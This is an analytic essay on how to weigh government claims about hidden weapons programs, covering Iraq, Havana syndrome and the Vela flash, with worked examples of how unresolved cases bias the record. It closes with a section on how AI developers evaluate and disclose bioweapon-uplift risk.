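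Officials and investigators also define politicization differently. The Senate committee looked for officials who had tried to make analysts change a judgment. Robert Hutchings, who later led the National Intelligence Council, thought this was too narrow. He told the Foreign Relations Committee's staff that when officials keep returning for the same answer, they create a "culture of conformity" even if analysts resist each time. He thought the WMD Commission had missed this. By his definition, the pressure over Cuba was politicization even though the agencies won the argument about wording.

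The Iraq case offers a partial test of whether political pressure alone produced the agencies' findings. The administration wanted evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda at least as badly as it wanted evidence of weapons, and it pushed hard for both. In 2008 the Senate committee, by then under Democratic control, compared officials' speeches with the intelligence. According to Prados, it found that the agencies' reporting supported most of the claims about weapons, though officials had overstated the certainty and left out disagreements. The reporting did not support the claims of an alliance. The Republican minority objected that the committee had ignored similar statements by Democrats and had examined only finished reports, but neither objection changes this contrast. Pressure alone did not produce a finding of an alliance, so the finding on weapons must also have depended on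 something else, most likely what analysts already believed about Saddam.

Analytic error explains most of the belief that Iraq had weapons, but political demand better explains why the public version sounded so certain. The White Paper's drafters had the secret text, including its doubts, and analytic error cannot explain why sentences lost those doubts within three days. Carelessness might explain one such omission, but hardly so many in the same direction. How much difference an accurate White Paper would have made is still disputed. If the administration had already decided on war, as Prados believes, an accurate version might have changed some votes in Congress without changing the decision.

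## How do unresolved cases bias the record?

Investigators could argue about who was to blame for the Iraq claims because searchers had already established that the weapons did not exist, but many claims are never settled. A comparison of vindicated and inflated warnings covers only settled claims, and true claims are usually easier to settle than false ones. One filled bomb can prove that a weapon exists, but to prove that none exists, searchers need free access to every place in the country where one could be, and they seldom get that without occupying the country.

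Whether a claim can be refuted also depends on how specific it is. The American visitors to Kumchang-ri could show that its tunnels held no reactor because the claim named that site. They could not have refuted a claim that North Korea had a reactor somewhere underground.

### A worked example

Suppose governments make 100 claims about hidden weapons, half of them true. Outsiders eventually settle 80 percent of the true claims but only 20 percent of the false ones.

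| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unsettled | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Of the 50 settled claims, 40 were vindicated, while 40 of the 50 unsettled claims are false. A historian who studied only the settled claims would think that governments were right 80 percent of the time, when they were right half the time.

The size of the bias depends on how much more often true claims get settled than false ones:

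odds in the settled record = real odds × (share of true claims settled ÷ share of false claims settled)

Here the real odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 80 ÷ 20, so the odds in the settled record are 4 to 1.

In this example, learning that a claim is still unsettled should lower its chance of being true from 50 to 20 percent. Applying the same drop to claims about a country that lets nobody in would be a mistake. If outsiders settle only 10 percent of the true claims about such a country and 2 percent of the false ones, then out of 100 claims, half of them true, they settle five true claims and one false one. The settled record is 83 percent vindicated. But 45 of the 94 unsettled claims are true, about 48 percent, so learning that a claim is unsettled barely changes its chance of being true.

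### Biases in the other direction

A false claim that starts a war can be investigated more thoroughly than any true one. The Iraq Survey Group settled several false claims by searching Iraq under occupation. If outsiders settled 80 percent of the false claims in the example, the record would contain 40 vindicated and 40 inflated claims, and the bias would disappear.

An accurate warning can also look wrong because the accused state reacts to it. If a state quietly stops its secret work after another government accuses it, inspectors who arrive later find nothing. Without the defectors and the Kremlin papers, the partly cleared Soviet germ weapons sites might have made the British and American charge look exaggerated. Many people would remember the warning about Ukraine as a false alarm if Putin had called off the invasion because Washington exposed it. If 10 of the 40 vindicated claims in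 the example looked like false alarms for this reason, the record would show 30 vindicated and 20 inflated, or 60 percent vindicated.

Officials can abuse this argument, because anyone whose warning doesn't come true can say that it worked. To support that claim, they need separate evidence that the work existed and then stopped. The National Intelligence Council claimed to have such evidence in 2007, when it judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program mainly because of international pressure. The public could not inspect that evidence either.

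Governments may also confirm a claim but keep the proof secret. Britain and the United States had protested to Moscow in private about Soviet germ weapons, so someone relying on newspapers in 1991 would have listed that claim as unresolved.

### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the remote ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, so the light flares, dims and then returns for longer. Vela satellites had recorded about forty such signals before, and other evidence had confirmed a nuclear test each time.

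Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel. After ABC News broke the story that October, the State Department acknowledged an indication that a small nuclear explosion might have occurred. President Jimmy Carter had reason to hope that it had not, because a confirmed test by either country would have put pressure on him to impose sanctions in the run-up to an election.

Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked a panel of outside scientists led by Jack Ruina of MIT to review the secret data. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. Readings of the second flash from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way they had not for known explosions, which suggested that the light came from close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected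 sunlight.

Scientists at Los Alamos, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory disagreed. The Navy's scientists had detected underwater sounds that seemed to fit an explosion, and a radio telescope in Puerto Rico had recorded an unusual ripple in the upper atmosphere. In a 2018 article in Science & Global Security, Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright added that sheep slaughtered in Australia that autumn had radioactive iodine in their thyroids, and that the weather could have carried fallout there. This form of iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it could not have come from the atmospheric tests of earlier years.

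A test now seems more likely than not, but each signal is faint and could have another cause, and American aircraft that searched for fallout found none. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. The entry, which he published in 2010, records his advisers' view and is not separate evidence of an explosion.

South Africa later dismantled its bombs and opened its records to international inspectors, who found no sign that it had tested one. Israel has never opened its nuclear weapons work to inspectors or admitted to a test. The case therefore remains unresolved, and clearing South Africa has been much easier than proving an Israeli test would be.

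### Russian germ weapons work after 1992

Yeltsin's admission settled what the Soviet Union had done but not whether Russia had stopped. He promised to dismiss the officers who had run the program, but according to Leitenberg they kept their posts. Britain and the United States said the work was still going on in September 1992.

Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that access to the former Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites had assured outsiders that the work there was now legitimate. That access is poor evidence about the three military laboratories that stayed closed, because a government hiding something would open the sites where it had nothing to hide.

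The other public evidence is thin. In February 2012 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, called for weapons based on "new physical principles", including genetic ones. Leitenberg found the statement very troubling and noted that nobody had withdrawn or clarified it. But Putin also listed "geophysical" and "psychophysical" weapons, so the statement looks more like an ambition than a description of existing work.

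The American position has hardened since. The State Department's 2021 report on treaty compliance stated that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program, and later reports repeated the charge. Russia denies it, and the public versions contain little of the evidence. The charge is believable because the same military had lied about the same kind of work for two decades. But that history was already known in 2014, and outsiders cannot tell how much new information lies behind the firmer wording.

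Moscow also had an unresolved case. As Wellerstein recounts, Soviet officials were convinced that the United States was breaking the germ weapons treaty, because that is what they would have done. The FBI and the Army had stopped planting false reports of a secret American program by mid-1971, but they had no believable way to retract them, and two decades of searches that found nothing did not convince Moscow that the United States was innocent. This was a real case of a false claim that stayed unsettled, like the 40 in the example.

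### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats in Havana began reporting vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms like those of a head injury. Hundreds of officials around the world have since reported similar episodes, which the US government calls anomalous health incidents. The disputed claim is that a foreign state, usually said to be Russia, injured some of these people with a weapon that emits pulses of radio waves or microwaves.

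In the case of anomalous health incidents, patients, legislators and journalists blamed a foreign adversary, while the intelligence agencies were doubtful. Both sides rely on secret evidence. The agencies first gave their joint view in detail in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023), judging it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. They repeated this judgment in January 2025, but two agencies now partly disagreed, as described in the Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025).

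| Question | Five agencies | The other two |
|---|---|---|
| Did a foreign actor cause any of the reported incidents? | Very unlikely | One said unlikely, one abstained |
| Does a foreign actor have a weapon that could cause such symptoms? | Very unlikely | One said likely, one said a roughly even chance |
| Has a foreign actor used a new kind of weapon on even a small group? | Very unlikely | One said a roughly even chance, one said unlikely |

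On the American agencies' scale, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, so even the majority did not rule out an attack. The two dissenting agencies had low confidence in their even-chance judgments. They had changed their positions because of reports that foreign research on such weapons was advancing, which bears more on whether a weapon exists than on whether anyone used it.

The agencies pointed to years of searching that had tied no foreign actor to any incident, and to medical research that found no consistent set of injuries among the patients. William Burns, the CIA director under President Joe Biden, took office expecting to find Russia responsible and gradually changed his mind, according to *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* (Lillis, 2026). His change of view is some evidence against Russian responsibility, because it went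 against his expectation. The FBI suggested in an internal 2019 report that the cases might be "social contagion", meaning that symptoms spread as people heard about them, according to *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (The New York Times, 2026), a review of a book that argues Russia carried out attacks. But the agencies accepted in 2025 that the patients' symptoms were genuine.

The case for an attack has also grown. In 2022 a panel advising the intelligence agencies found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could "plausibly" explain some episodes. Late in the Biden administration the government secretly paid more than $10 million for a device that emits pulsed radio waves. Lillis reports that it contains Russian components but is not entirely Russian. *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Aaron Cody, relays a CBS report that the device came from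 a Russian criminal network and that animal tests produced injuries like those people had reported. It also cites three former officers who said investigators had dismissed a CIA cable supporting the claim that a suspected Russian operative was traveling when an American attaché's wife fell ill in Tbilisi. Burns denies any cover-up.

If the animal tests hold up, they show that such a weapon is possible, but not that anyone used it on diplomats. It is also hard to compare the animals' injuries with the patients' while doctors disagree about whether the patients share an injury. Evidence of where suspected operatives were at the time of each incident would be more useful, provided investigators also counted the incidents when no operative was nearby.

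In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew both assessments. According to The Washington Times (2026), her office accused the analysts of leaving out intelligence that did not fit, suppressing alternative views, relying on an ethically flawed medical study and limiting intelligence collection to protect a conclusion "which relied on the absence of evidence". If analysts did limit the search, its failure to find a culprit is much weaker evidence that there was none. But outsiders cannot see the intelligence that the analysts supposedly left out, so the accusation also rests on secret evidence.

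The withdrawal removed an official judgment against the attack theory without confirming it. Rick Crawford, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called the assessments "fraudulent and manufactured". He complained in the committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard's Recall* (2026) that such assessments carry great weight when officials declassify them for public messaging. The White Paper on Iraq supports him on that point. But his side had also taken a position. The committee's *Crawford, CIA Subcommittee Release Interim Report on Havana Syndrome* (2024) had already called a foreign role in some cases increasingly likely.

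In July 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Havana Syndrome team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects team, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon disburses Havana Syndrome compensation, rebrands team focused on ‘Directed Energy Bio-Effects’* (2026). The Pentagon also announced nearly $3 million in compensation. Neither step is much evidence of an attack, because the new name assumes the disputed cause and Biden's officials had supported compensation without blaming Russia.

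On 17 November 2026 the House Intelligence Committee voted to release an unclassified report on its own investigation. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government task force has also hired Anomaly 6, a company that tracks phones. Phone records could in principle supply the missing location evidence, but for now the claim is unresolved.

The case may stay unresolved even if investigators are honest. Doctors examined some patients long after their symptoms began, and a beam of energy leaves no bullet or residue. The agencies said they could not rule out a few attacks because they could not examine every location. Officials have attributed the vast majority of reports to other causes, so the remaining claim is that a small number of unidentified people were attacked. That claim is more plausible than one about hundreds of attacks, but much harder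 to refute.

### Counting the open cases

How unresolved claims are treated can change the apparent record more than any new discovery. Of sixteen claims from the Cold War and later, six were vindicated: the Soviet germ weapons program, the Sverdlovsk leak, the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Novichok agents, North Korean uranium enrichment and the invasion of Ukraine. Five were inflated: yellow rain, the Soviet nuclear tests, al-Shifa, Kumchang-ri and Iraq's weapons in 2003. Five are unresolved: the Vela flash, Russian germ weapons after 1992, Havana syndrome, the charge that Cuba was researching germ weapons, and the 2005 judgment that Iran was determined to build a bomb.

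| Treatment of unresolved claims | Share vindicated in the worked example | Share vindicated among the sixteen claims |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 40 of 50 (80 percent) | 6 of 11 (55 percent) |
| Counted as inflated | 40 of 100 (40 percent) | 6 of 16 (38 percent) |
| Counted as vindicated | 90 of 100 (90 percent) | 11 of 16 (69 percent) |

Half of the claims in the worked example are true, but none of the three methods gives that answer. The same sixteen claims can be used to argue that governments are usually wrong or that they are usually right. Splitting the Iraq case into separate claims about mobile laboratories, aluminum tubes and chemical stocks changes the result to 6 of 13, or 46 percent, with the open cases left out. The cases are not a random sample, so none of these percentages is a general success rate.

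A better method gives each open claim its own probability. Someone might put the Vela flash and the Russian work at 70 percent each, Iran at 50, Cuba at 30 and Havana syndrome at 20. These add up to 2.4 expected true claims, which brings the total to 8.4 of 16, or about 53 percent. The probabilities are guesses, but another reader can dispute each one on its evidence. Counting every open case as a failure, or every one as a success, also assigns a probability of 0 or 100 percent to claims that nobody has been able to check.

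## Which warning signs were visible at the time?

The table below covers the sixteen claims counted so far and five more cases, with one row each. Warning signs are useful only if someone could have seen them before the outcome was known, so the corroboration and access columns record what existed while officials were pressing the claim. Pressure is "high" when the accusing government already had a policy that the claim would help. Scale includes size, output and timing.

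| Claim | Best source | Independent corroboration then | Political pressure | Outside access then | What settled it | Existence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons, 1990 | Insider with direct access | Second insider by 1992 | Low | Staged visits from 1991 | Yeltsin's admission, Kremlin papers | Vindicated | Vindicated |
| Sverdlovsk leak, 1980 | Second-hand reports, images | Partial | High | None until 1992 | Map of victims and wind | Vindicated | Deaths overstated |
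| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 | Satellite images | Little needed | High | Some visits | Soviet admission | Vindicated | As charged |
| Novichok agents, 1992 | Insider with direct access | Two other scientists from the program | Low | None | Salisbury samples | Vindicated | Unknown |
| North Korean enrichment, 2002 | Purchases, supplier network | Partial | High | None | Hecker's visit | Vindicated | Timing unresolved |
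| Invasion of Ukraine, 2021–22 | Intercepts, images | Yes for troops, little for intent | Some | Commercial images | The invasion | Vindicated | Troops about right |
| Libya's Rabta chemical weapons plant, 1988 | Images, intercepted calls | West German inquiry | High | Brief press tour | German trial, Libya's 2004 declaration | Vindicated | Output overstated |
| Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2008 | Photographs from inside | Satellite images | Low | One inspection, after Israel had bombed it | Uranium traces, UN inspectors' 2011 finding | Vindicated | About right |
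| Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, on Iraq's past weapons, 1995 | Insider with direct access | Iraqi papers | Some | UN inspectors | Iraqi admissions, postwar search | Vindicated | Vindicated |
| Missile gap (a Soviet lead in long-range missiles), 1957–61 | Test flights, forecasts | None | High | Spy flights only | Satellite photographs | Missiles existed | Greatly overstated |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Refugees, samples | Other laboratories found nothing | High | Samples, not sites | Repeat tests, new interviews, bees | Inflated | Inflated |
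| Soviet nuclear tests, 1984 | Seismic readings | Disputed | High | None until 1988 | Joint experiment | Inflated | Inflated |
| Al-Shifa factory, 1998 | One soil sample | None | High | Open after the strike | Tests for the owner | Inflated | Inflated |
| Kumchang-ri tunnels, 1998 | Inference from construction | None | Some | Visits in 1999 and 2000 | Those visits | Inflated | Inflated |
| Iraq's weapons, 2003 | One informant, purchases | Apparent only | High | UN inspectors from November 2002 | Search under occupation | Inflated | Inflated |
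| Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 | Purchases | Little | Low until 1990 | Declared sites only | Inspectors after the war | Rightly suspected | Understated |
| Vela flash, 1979 | Satellite light sensors | Faint, disputed signals | Against the claim | None | Nothing yet | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Russian germ weapons after 1992 | Undisclosed | None public | Some | Military laboratories closed | Nothing yet | Unresolved | Unresolved |
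| Cuban germ weapons research, 2002 | Informants of doubtful access | None public | High | Tours offered | Nothing yet | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Iran's determination to build a bomb, 2005 | Undisclosed | None public | High | Declared sites only | Nothing yet | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Havana syndrome, 2016 onwards | Patients' accounts | Disputed | Both ways | Patients, not suspects | Nothing yet | Unresolved | Unresolved |

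Nine claims were vindicated and six were inflated. The missile gap claim counts as inflated because the gap was its main point. Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 falls in neither group because the agencies underestimated it.

### How well each column sorts the outcomes

The type of source separates the two groups best. In seven of the nine vindicated cases, all but Sverdlovsk and North Korean enrichment, the best source had seen, done or recorded what officials alleged. None of the six inflated claims had such a source, but two appeared to, because the Hmong refugees and Curveball said they had seen what they described. A source's access is therefore a more useful sign when someone has confirmed it.

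Even a source with good access does not help the public if his account changes before it reaches them. In *The Iraq WMD Intelligence Failure*, Jervis (2010) points out that Hussein Kamel told his interviewers Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. The public heard that he had said the programs were continuing.

Independent corroboration separates vindicated from inflated claims almost as well. No inflated claim had it, and among the vindicated claims only Krasnoyarsk largely lacked it. But outsiders have trouble judging whether a claim has it, since the 2003 Iraq claim looked like one of the best corroborated on the list until investigators traced the reports to their origins.

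Political pressure is a weaker warning sign. It was high in five of the six inflated cases, all but Kumchang-ri, and in four of the nine vindicated ones (Sverdlovsk, Krasnoyarsk, North Korean enrichment and Rabta). High pressure was about 1.9 times as common among the inflated claims. Taken at face value, that ratio would lower a claim's chance of being true from 50 percent to about 35.

Low pressure may be more informative, as all three claims made under low pressure held up. For example, Washington had not been looking for the al-Kibar reactor. According to the Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group, Israeli intelligence about it surprised the Bush administration. Similarly, Jervis found that American agencies did better on Iraq when their judgments went against the administration's policy, as with their doubts about an alliance with al-Qaeda, though he added that this might be a coincidence.

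Outside access helps predict whether a claim will be settled, but not whether it is true. All five unresolved claims involved places or people that outsiders could not fully examine. What outsiders found when they got in is a better guide to whether a claim was true. They found nothing incriminating at Kumchang-ri, al-Shifa or the Iraqi sites they inspected before the war, and all three claims were inflated. The main exception is the Soviet germ weapons program, where the hosts had removed much of the evidence before the 1991 visits.

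When there were no inspectors in Iraq, analysts supposed that Saddam "would have been crazy not to rebuild his weapons" and had very little intelligence to test the idea, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Jervis (2017) observes in *The mother of all post-mortems* that neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered when inspectors returned and Saddam finally cooperated. He suspects that American officers had realized the war would happen whatever they wrote, but he is less sure about the British.

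People at the time could see only whether a claim named something a visitor could check, not how it would eventually be settled. The claims about Krasnoyarsk and al-Shifa both named something checkable, but only the Krasnoyarsk claim was true.

Officials were more reliable about whether a threat existed than about its scale. In eleven of the rows, the alleged threat existed, but officials overstated its scale at Sverdlovsk and Rabta and in the missile gap, and understated it for Iraq before 1991. In two more, Novichok and North Korean enrichment, the scale or timing is still unclear.

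### Cues available before the outcome

Some of the best-known explanations of the Iraq failure depend on evidence that appeared after the war. Helfont quotes Saddam telling his leadership in a closed meeting in the late 1990s that "we have nothing; not even one screw", but outsiders learned of the remark only from captured records, so it was not a warning sign at the time. Those records also undercut a popular theory that Saddam had hinted at hidden weapons to deter Iran, so the theory is not a warning sign either.

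Other signs were visible only to officials at the time, such as the confidence levels that the CIA cut from the public Iraq paper and the German warnings about Curveball. People outside government could see the following cues.

| Cue | Who could see it in time | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has confirmed that the source was in a position to know | Officials, rarely the public | Sverdlovsk and North Korean enrichment were true without such a source |
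| The supporting reports have separate origins | Officials who traced them | Krasnoyarsk was true on satellite images alone |
| Outsiders repeated the test or visited the site and found nothing | Officials, and often the public | A guilty state can clear the site first |
| The specialists closest to the question disagree | Officials, and the public if someone publishes the dissent | French military intelligence doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine |
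| The claim grows firmer without new evidence | Anyone comparing successive public reports | The new evidence may be secret |
| The claim is awkward for the government making it | Usually the public too | Convenient claims can be true, as with Krasnoyarsk and Rabta |

Public reports on Iraq show why a claim that grows firmer is an ambiguous sign. The Carnegie Endowment compared the unclassified assessments that intelligence agencies regularly sent to Congress. From 1998 to 2001, the agencies reported no hard evidence that any chemical or biological weapons remained. In 2002 their assessments became much more alarming, apparently without new evidence. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, told Congress in July 2003 that the coalition had seen existing evidence "in a dramatic new light" after the attacks of September 11. He said this after the invasion, but anyone could have compared the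 reports before it.

Jervis disagrees about the cause. He argues that much of the change followed new secret reports, including Curveball's from 2000 and the 2001 analysis of the aluminum tubes, both of which were wrong. Readers of the public assessments would have been right to ask what had changed, but they could not have known whether it was the evidence, the mood or both.

### What larger samples show

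Famous cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because people remember them for being unusual. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by fifteen Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts attached a probability to each forecast, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would start an offensive war within six months. Outside experts then determined whether the events had happened.

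The analysts were on the right side of even odds 94 percent of the time and wrong in about 90 forecasts. They also tended to be too cautious. Their forecasts matched events better when the researchers changed 75 percent to 90 and 25 percent to 10. The analysts were more cautious on questions that mattered more to policymakers, the reverse of what happened to the public claims about Iraq.

The researchers excluded the roughly 20 percent of numbered forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, and other forecasts worded too vaguely to be given a number. When they gave these forecasts middling scores, the average squared error rose from 0.074 to 0.090 for the first group and 0.097 for the second. On this scale, 0 is perfect and always saying 50 percent would score 0.25. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found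 good accuracy but too little confidence. It found no evidence that the analysts had done well mainly because the questions were easy.

These results come from one government's analysts and mostly concern events that became public within about a year. A weapon may stay hidden for decades, so analysts get much less feedback on whether they were right. The Canadian sample also includes forecasts regardless of their political use. Officials who want to make a public case can pick the few judgments that support it, and the errors may be concentrated among those.

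In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found the opposite bias in more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials. The officials were overconfident and too often judged false statements to be true. One possible reason for the difference is that managers had reviewed the Canadian forecasts, and analysts knew they would have to defend them.

A smaller sample, on nuclear weapons, is closer to the claims in the table. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a study of American estimates of foreign nuclear programs in 2014. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper with almost the same title, covered sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated their progress much more often than it had underestimated it or got it right, mainly for reasons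 connected with policy. Koch's *Weapons grade* gives Montgomery's 2010 count as nine overestimates out of sixteen.

All sixteen states were thought to have pursued a bomb, so the sample can show errors about scale and timing but is little help in estimating how often agencies accuse a state with no program. The coding is also open to dispute. Montgomery's nine included North Korea, whose uranium enrichment he thought doubtful, but in November of that year Hecker walked through the enrichment plant. Recoding North Korea would reduce the count to eight of the sixteen. A later comparison of American, British and German estimates, described by Good Authority, lists North Korea among the programs the United States underestimated.

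Overestimates can have causes other than current policy. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Cold War estimators leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could mean defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more protection than needed. Agencies have also underestimated threats. The Jewish Policy Center notes that six weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, American intelligence was confident that such a test was at least two years away.

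### The hindsight objection

Jervis warns that a reasonable judgment can turn out to be wrong, which complicates any list of warning signs. He thinks it implausible that investigators would have written the same critical reports about Iraq if searchers had found the weapons. In his view, the Senate committee almost always treated the inferences that proved correct as the reasonable ones. In 2002 Saddam had a history of making, using and hiding such weapons, and no one, including opponents of the war, offered an account of his behavior close to what we now believe. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* quotes Jervis calling the mistaken reading "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives".

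Soon after the Senate report, Levi (2004) similarly argued in *Uncertainty and WMD* that perfect intelligence work would still have left the decision on war unclear, and that better intelligence would have made it less clear.

Others think Jervis was too forgiving. Armstrong, a former national intelligence officer, disputed his account in a letter to The New York Review of Books (2010). Thomas Powers, who had reviewed the book there, argued in the same publication that the agencies made exactly the error the White House wanted and were "wrong in every particular". The direction of the error is fair evidence of pressure, though intelligence services in countries that opposed the war made the same mistake. The size of the error is weaker evidence, because Powers knew it only after the search.

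The cues in the list could have made a careful observer less certain that Iraq had weapons without convincing them that it had disarmed. Suppose, with invented figures, that Saddam's record alone justified an 80 percent chance that he had weapons, or odds of 4 to 1, and that Curveball and the tubes added nothing. If inspectors would have missed real weapons 40 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the odds to 1.6 to 1, or 62 percent. A second, equally good search of different places that also found nothing would lower the chance to 39 percent. Jervis can therefore be right about the judgment of October 2002, even though the failure to revise it in early 2003 was a mistake on the evidence then available.

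The objection also affects how we read the table. Jervis writes that successes "rarely call for detailed, let alone critical, scrutiny", so we know far more about flawed reasoning in the failures. Several inquiries went through the Iraq files, but nobody did the same for the Krasnoyarsk radar. Sverdlovsk is one of the few vindicated claims whose evidence outsiders have examined closely, and they found hearsay and a false premise about the army's role. Such flaws may be common in successful warnings too.

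*Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (Jervis, 2006) criticizes the Iraq inquiries for not comparing failures with other cases. It suggests that a more useful measure is how often the agencies do better than informed observers without access to secrets. Nobody has measured that for the claims in the table.

### How much weight the cases can bear

Fifteen settled cases is a very small sample. If political pressure were unrelated to the outcome, a split at least as uneven as the one in the table would still arise by chance about one time in six. The split by source type looks much stronger, since the probability of one at least that uneven arising by chance is only about 1 in 180. But that probability depends on knowing which sources really had access. If we code the refugees and Curveball as they appeared at the time, it rises to about one in eight.

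Those calculations also assume that the cases are independent, which they are not. Nine of the twenty-one rows concern Moscow and three concern Iraq. The agencies' underestimate of Iraq before 1991 helped cause their overestimate in 2003, and the Sverdlovsk leak came from the same Soviet program that Pasechnik described. Washington made or joined most of the accusations. We also chose the cases because people still argue about them, and we coded them knowing how they ended.

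The most trustworthy warning signs are those that can be justified without relying on these cases. For example, an informant who was never in the laboratory cannot know what happened there, and two reports from one forger contain no more information than one. The reasoning is less definite for political pressure, because officials may want a claim to be true for years before someone finds good evidence for it.

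## What do AI developers ask the public to take on trust about bioweapons?

Most of the claims in the table were accusations by one government against another, whereas AI developers warn about their own products. Since 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models, have each told the public that one of its models might help someone make a biological weapon. They publish some of their methods and scores, but outsiders cannot inspect most of the evidence, so these warnings rest largely on secret evidence.

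### Uplift, thresholds and information hazards

Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with other resources such as the internet. If 2 people in 100 could complete a task with a search engine and 6 in 100 could with a model, the uplift is threefold, or four percentage points. Both figures matter, because a one-in-a-million chance is still tiny when tripled. A model that recites a dangerous fact gives no uplift if anyone could find the fact online just as easily.

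Uplift also depends on the user. A model may help a student who has never worked in a laboratory but not a trained virologist. The reverse can happen if only an expert can spot the model's mistakes. A claim about uplift is therefore vague unless the developer names the model, the user, the task and the comparison.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological weapons, among others, according to Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must add safeguards when a model reaches the threshold or when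 the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. New safeguards can therefore mean either that the company has found a danger or that it has not ruled one out.

An information hazard is harm that could result from publishing true information. For example, a guide for grading weapons plans would show which steps matter most, which could help a would-be attacker write a better plan. A developer has good reason to withhold such a guide, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of people in a trial or the range of possible scores.

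### "We cannot rule it out"

A developer that says "we have shown it" claims that its tests establish a dangerous level of uplift, while "we cannot rule it out" means only that the tests leave the possibility open. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it sees more than a 10 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold would make the same announcement at 15 percent as at 85 percent. Like an agency that fears missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, it could be honest every time and still be wrong in most of its warnings.

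A developer with poor tests can also truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" about almost any capable model, because its tests can rule out very little. Ho and Berg found this problem in the most common kind of test, a set of questions with fixed answers. A low score is good evidence that a model gives little help with weapons, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out most of the practical difficulty. As models approached full marks, these tests could no longer reassure anyone, but they were no better at showing danger.

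### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

| Model and date | Whom it might help | What the company claimed | What it published | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | People with basic technical training | It could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold | Trial design, scores and some cut-offs | The grading guide and the participants' plans |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Novices | It had no definitive evidence of the danger but rated the model "High" as a precaution | Scores on written tests | Most of the questions |
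| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | People with few resources | The model had reached an early-warning level set below the threshold | A summary of the result | The detailed tests behind it |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Well-resourced groups | Without safeguards, the model could give significant uplift | A system card | How the model behaves without safeguards |

The first three warnings are precautionary. OpenAI said it was applying its "High" rating, a threshold in its own safety rules, without proof. Google DeepMind's early-warning level is meant to trigger before a model reaches the real threshold. Only the June 2026 statement says that a model can give significant help.

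Anthropic has described the evidence behind the Opus 4 decision in the most detail. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used the internet, while others also used Claude without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), an advocacy group's comparison of seven developers, adds that the groups had 8 to 10 people each and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than the control group.

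The trial measured how well people could plan on paper, without having to obtain materials or work in a laboratory. Anthropic called such trials "imperfect proxies" for real attempts. Each group was so small that one or two unusually able participants could shift its average.

Ho and Berg could not make sense of one of the trial's published cut-offs. Anthropic had said that a fivefold uplift would suggest significant additional risk, but the internet group scored 25 percent on average, so a fivefold uplift would require an average of 125 percent. The company had not said whether a score could exceed 100 percent. An information hazard can't explain that omission, because knowing the maximum score would not help anyone build a weapon.

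Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. The system card for Opus 4, the report released with the model, describes 33 questions on biological weapons. The cut-off for concern was beating experts on at least 27. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than an earlier model, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. On a test of laboratory problem-solving in virology, Opus 4 beat the experts' average of 22.1 percent, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged not to need the stronger safeguards. An outside expert who questioned Opus 4 for two days thought it unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree.

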